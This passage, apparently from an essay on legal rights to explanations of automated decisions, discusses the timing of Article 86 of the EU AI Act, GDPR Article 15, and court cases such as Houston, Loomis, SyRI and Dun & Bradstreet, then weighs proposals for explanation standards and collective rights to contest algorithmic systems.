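Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July and postponed the application date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in credit assessment, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a separate part of the Act from the main requirements for these systems, so it is debatable whether the delay covers it too. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and an applicant would be unwise to count on it before December 2027.

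For now, Article 15 of the GDPR, as the Court of Justice has interpreted it, is the safer basis for a request. The rules may change again, because the AI amendments were only part of a larger package. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the European Commission published that package in November 2025.

### Secrecy, complexity and the people who built the systems

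| Case | Who could not see what | Main cause | Did the makers understand the system? | Did the court find a hindrance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | Teachers and the district: how SAS calculated the scores | Secrecy, and scores that depended on one another | Apparently | Yes for contesting a score, no for knowing the standard |
| Loomis | The defendant and the judge: how COMPAS weighed the answers | Secrecy | Apparently | No, because he could challenge the answers and the scores |
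| SyRI | The public and the court: the model and the data it used | Secrecy | Yes, if it was a simple decision tree | Yes, for people's defence and for the court's own review |
| Dun & Bradstreet | The customer: how the company reached its rating | Secrecy | Apparently | Yes if she gets no explanation, no if she only lacks the formula |

In these cases, teachers, a customer and three Dutch judges were unable to check something important. Nobody showed that the developers couldn't understand their own systems, although no court looked into this closely. The cases are therefore good evidence against the idea that opacity hinders only developers.

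The cases provide much less evidence about opacity that comes from complexity than from secrecy. Philosophers who define opacity as what puzzles skilled people could reply that these disputes were about ordinary secrets. The Houston expert's failure to reproduce the scores suggests that complexity may become a problem once a court has dealt with secrecy, but the expert still lacked some of SAS's information. Lawsuits are also a biased sample, because someone has to know that a system exists and be able to pay a lawyer.

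None of the four courts ordered a developer to publish its model. The Texas court thought the right remedy for an unconstitutional policy was to overturn it and keep the trade secrets confidential. The Wisconsin court required warnings, the Dutch court removed the legal basis for using the system, and the Court of Justice sent disputed secrets to an authority or a judge. Courts can evidently address the harm that opacity causes without making a system transparent to everyone.

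### Whether officials already meet the right standard

Some lawyers, including the author of Verfassungsblog's *Thoughts on the Black Box* (2022), think governments should hold machines to the standard of explanation they already apply to human officials, "no more, no less". Someone whose claim for a benefit fails is not told what happened in the caseworker's brain. She receives the legal basis for the decision, usually in standard wording, and instructions for appealing. The post argues that this protects her because it lets her challenge the decision, which a mathematical description of a system would not do. Zerilli and colleagues make a similar argument, but they base it on how people normally explain actions rather than on what the law uses reasons for.

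The post also proposes a test modelled on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A human caseworker and a system each draft a decision on the same case. A senior official, who doesn't know which draft is which, bases the final decision on the more convincing one. The system then learns from the result. The agency remains responsible for the decision, and anyone can question it about its reasons in ordinary language.

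The test would show whether a system can write a legally adequate decision, but not whether its draft gives the real reason for its recommendation. A senior official who sees one persuasive draft at a time would also miss a pattern of discrimination, though the post suggests that systems could help find hidden biases by searching many past decisions.

The existing standard may also be more demanding than the post implies. The Houston court applied rules from earlier cases about dismissed employees and a drug test, and the district failed to meet them. A letter telling a teacher that her score was too low gave the ground for her dismissal but didn't let her show that the score was wrong.

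European data protection law, by contrast, treats automated decisions differently from human ones. A bank must give the kind of explanation required in CK when an automated system refuses someone a loan, but Articles 15 and 22 don't require one when a loan officer makes that decision without such a system. Zerilli and colleagues could fairly call this a double standard.

The post limits its proposal to fairly routine written cases in which past decisions matter a lot. It also acknowledges that people may trust a standard letter less if it comes from a machine than from a person, and that the approach assumes today's explanations are good enough. If they aren't, copying them into new systems could make them harder to improve.

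### What an explanation leaves untouched

Smith thinks the focus on transparency treats automated decisions as an information problem and misses questions of power. A person who is told why an agency denied her a benefit may still not learn that the training data were biased or that a private company shaped the system to suit its own interests. When several organisations build a system together, it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Many people don't know their rights, and an agency can produce the required documents without treating anyone more fairly.

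Some of these complaints are reasons to inform auditors as well as applicants, because an auditor with enough access could discover biased data and commercial contracts. But Smith is right that information alone doesn't give anyone the power to change a system. CK won a final court ruling and still couldn't get her explanation. Smith recommends involving citizens when governments introduce such systems, and monitoring the systems publicly afterwards.

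In *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, Kaminski and Malgieri (2025) propose that groups should have a right to contest AI systems. They argue that the harm often falls on whole communities, and that a successful challenge should be able to change a system's design or end its use. They also warn that many existing laws only encourage organisations to consult the people affected, without saying how or requiring them to act on the answers.

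The cases give this proposal some support. A union brought the Houston case. In the SyRI case, the successful claims came from organisations, and the court declared the claims of two individuals inadmissible. An organisation can pay for experts and compare many people's experiences. It can also sue on behalf of people who, like those with a SyRI risk report, may not know that a system has judged them.
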